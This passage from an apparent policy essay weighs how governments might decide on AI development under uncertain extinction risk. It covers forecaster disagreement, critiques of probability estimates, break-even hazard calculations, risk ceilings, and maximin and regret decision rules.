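The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group and a more structured debate, which Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. Eleven people who were worried about AI worked with eleven skeptics, most of them superforecasters. They looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. At the end, the worried group still put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent.

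Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024) reports that the remaining disagreement was mostly about the more distant future and about who has the burden of proof. Worried participants thought building something smarter than people was dangerous unless someone could show otherwise, while skeptics wanted strong evidence before believing in an unprecedented outcome. More data on present AI systems can't easily settle that disagreement, so a government that waits until 2030 for the experts to agree may find that they still don't.

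### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on estimated probabilities of AI extinction. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify such a probability to a skeptic.

No past event closely resembles extinction by AI, so a forecaster cannot estimate its probability by counting similar events, as an insurer does with car accidents. People have compared it to the Industrial Revolution and the extinction of animal species, but neither shows whether anyone will build superhuman AI or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds that a trend line through deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low risk, but that this estimate would apply to existing AI rather than superhuman AI.

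A forecaster could also derive the probability from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to estimate how often large ones happen. Whether AI causes extinction depends on future inventions and on what governments and companies do, and no accepted theory predicts either.

That leaves personal judgment, which could still deserve trust if the forecaster had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor object that an ordinary record is almost no evidence of how well someone estimates small probabilities. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. They calculate that telling the two apart with a common scoring rule would take on the order of 100 million forecasts.

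That number is so high partly because they assume that the forecasters answer different questions, few of them about rare events. Suppose instead that both answer the same 1,000 questions, all about events with true probabilities between 0 and 1 percent. About five of the events will happen, but the second forecaster's answers imply that ten will. The first forecaster will get the better score more than nine times out of ten, so researchers could detect people who exaggerate small risks. They would still have to assume that someone who is good at judging the risk of a dam failure or an epidemic is also good at judging the risk from AI.

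Much of this resembles Pindyck's case against IAMs. Like him, Narayanan and Kapoor complain that a number gives a guess more authority than it deserves. But Pindyck offered a survey of experts as the honest alternative to a model, while Narayanan and Kapoor think such a survey can mislead in the same way. They don't object to forecasting AI progress or its economic effects, where forecasters can build a track record.

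They also point out that people interpret the same probability very differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15 percent. In Jones's second model, with an η of 2 and no gain in life expectancy, 15 percent is three times the highest risk worth taking.

### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

Grace answers that governments can't avoid guessing, because whether they rush a technology or regulate it, they have to guess how its benefits compare with its harms. She would rather they used the stated guesses of many informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. The Doom Debates podcast went further in 2024 and accused the two authors of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, which treats a probability as a measure of how strongly someone believes something. On that view, people can always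 give a probability, even for an event that has never happened.

A government that accepts Jones's break-even risk of 4.9 percent, which counts only faster growth as a benefit, and lets AI go ahead is acting as if the risk were below that level, even if it never names a figure. But the decision doesn't show whether the government believes the risk is 4 percent or 0.001 percent. The Bayesian reply therefore shows that a government has to act as if the risk were above or below some threshold, but it doesn't make a survey average any more reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but they object that the probabilities given for AI extinction have too little evidence behind them to justify restricting what people may do.

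Molly Hickman of the forecasting platform Metaculus argues in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities make forecasters accountable, since others can track who was right about AI progress. That is a good reason to collect short-term forecasts, but the tournament's results so far suggest that these track records won't show whom to trust about extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. As a reader replied on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published their essay, uncertainty weakens the case on both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that a restriction would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in the essay that people who want to limit others' freedom must justify their estimates first. That is a view about who should bear the burden of proof,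 one of the points on which the worried and skeptical forecasters failed to agree.

### Comparing beliefs with a break-even risk

Economists who can't measure the extinction risk can still calculate how large it would have to be to change the decision. They then only need to judge whether the actual risk is above or below that level. In Jones's simple model, the break-even hazard is g/v, where g is the growth rate and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. If growth is 10 percent and a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the break-even hazard is 0.10/6, or 1.67 percent a year, and society should never run the AI if the hazard is higher than that.

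The line depends on the other inputs, about which economists have at least some evidence. If AI raises growth by only 5 percent a year, the line falls to 0.83 percent. If growth stays at 10 percent and the value of life varies by up to half in either direction, as in Jones's simulation of safety spending, the line ranges from 1.1 to 3.3 percent.

Survey answers can't be compared with this line directly, because they give a total risk and the line is a yearly rate. If a total risk P is spread evenly over n years of running AI, the yearly hazard is

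h = −ln(1 − P) / n

| Total risk | Over 3 years | Over 10 years | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (median superforecaster) | 0.13% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| 5% (median AI researcher) | 1.7% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 16.2% (mean AI researcher) | 5.9% | 1.8% | 0.6% |

A superforecaster who accepted Jones's other numbers would start running the AI in all three cases. The median AI researcher would refuse only if the danger were concentrated in about three years. The surveys didn't cover how long the danger would last, so a government would have to supply its own estimate.

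If adopting AI is instead a single gamble, the total risk is the right figure to use, but the threshold is less certain. It is 0.28 percent in Growiec and Prettner's baseline. In Jones's second model, it is 4.9 percent if AI only speeds up growth and 29 percent if AI also halves the death rate. Even the median superforecaster should reject AI at the 0.28 percent threshold, while even someone who believes the researchers' mean of 16.2 percent should accept it at the 29 percent threshold. The decision can therefore depend more on the choice of model than on whose risk estimate the government uses.

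### A ceiling on acceptable risk

A government could limit the risk developers may impose without weighing it against economic benefits, as regulators do for other dangers. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), suggested that industry should not expose any member of the public to more than a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of death. If a government applied that figure to AI, the limit would be 0.01 percent a year, about 170 times lower than Jones's break-even hazard.

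A ceiling on extinction risk doesn't require anyone to value extra growth or convert extinction into dollars. Someone still has to choose the limit, just as someone has to choose the climate target behind a carbon price. Enforcing the limit is harder. The operator of a chemical plant can use records of leaking valves and past accidents to show that it meets a risk limit, but an AI developer has no such records for extinction. The outcome therefore depends on who has the burden of proof, and hardly at all on the number chosen. The ceiling works as a ban if the developer has to prove that its system is safe enough, and it permits everything if the government has to prove that the system is too dangerous.

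Regulators can partly avoid this by tying the limit to something they can test, such as whether a model can break into well-protected computers without help. They could then tell when a company had exceeded the limit, though they would still be guessing how dangerous that was. Governments may impose some limits anyway. The panel's median expert gives a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

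### Rules that use no probability

The maximin rule ignores probabilities and picks the option with the best worst case. In *Maximin* (2020), Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein argued that it is usually a bad rule for regulators because it can sacrifice large benefits to avoid a remote danger. He found it more attractive when the worst outcome is catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability, but still saw a problem when precaution is very costly or gives up a chance of enormous gains. That problem could arise with AI.

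An invented example shows how much the choice of decision rule can matter. Suppose people have 40 years left to live, and each year is worth 6 years of consumption, for a total of 240. A safe AI would give them 80 years and raise the value of each to 7, for a total of 560. A dangerous AI would kill everyone immediately, for a total of 0. Regret is the difference between the total people get and the best total they could have had.

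| | AI is safe | AI is dangerous | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build AI | 560 | 0 | 0 | 240 |
| Don't build it | 240 | 240 | 240 | 320 |

Maximin rules out building the AI, and would even if the chance of danger were one in a trillion. Minimizing the largest regret, as Rennels and colleagues did for climate policy, leads to building it. If AI made people richer without lengthening their lives, a safe AI would be worth 280, the regret from not building it would fall to 40, and both criteria would rule out building it.

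The Bayesian reply still applies in part to both rules, because a government that adopts either one for lack of a probability acts as if it had assigned a rather extreme probability to AI being dangerous. With two options and two outcomes like these, minimizing the largest regret always leads to the same choice as assuming that AI is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and maximin leads to the same choice as assuming that AI is certain to be dangerous.

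Maximin has a further problem if humanity could also die out without AI, for example in a war or a pandemic. Every option then has the same worst case, so the rule can't be used to choose between them. Even if AI progresses rapidly, the panel's median expert attributes about two-thirds of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI and the rest to other dangers.

### Policies that suit many estimates

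Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk from AI is negligible. Better security at AI companies would be an example, because it also prevents ordinary theft. The reader who replied to them added that such policies should also help if the risk is high. This requirement is harder to meet, because a measure cheap enough for a skeptic to accept may do little against a 20 percent risk.

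Spending on safety research comes closer to passing both tests than a decision to build or ban AI does. Using Jones's values, spending a third of 1 percent of GDP for ten years pays for itself if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.03 percentage points. That is less than a hundredth of the risk for someone who accepts the AI researchers' median estimate of 5 percent, and about a twelfth for someone who agrees with the median superforecaster. The two could support the same budget while disagreeing more than tenfold about the risk, if both expected the research to lower it by that much.
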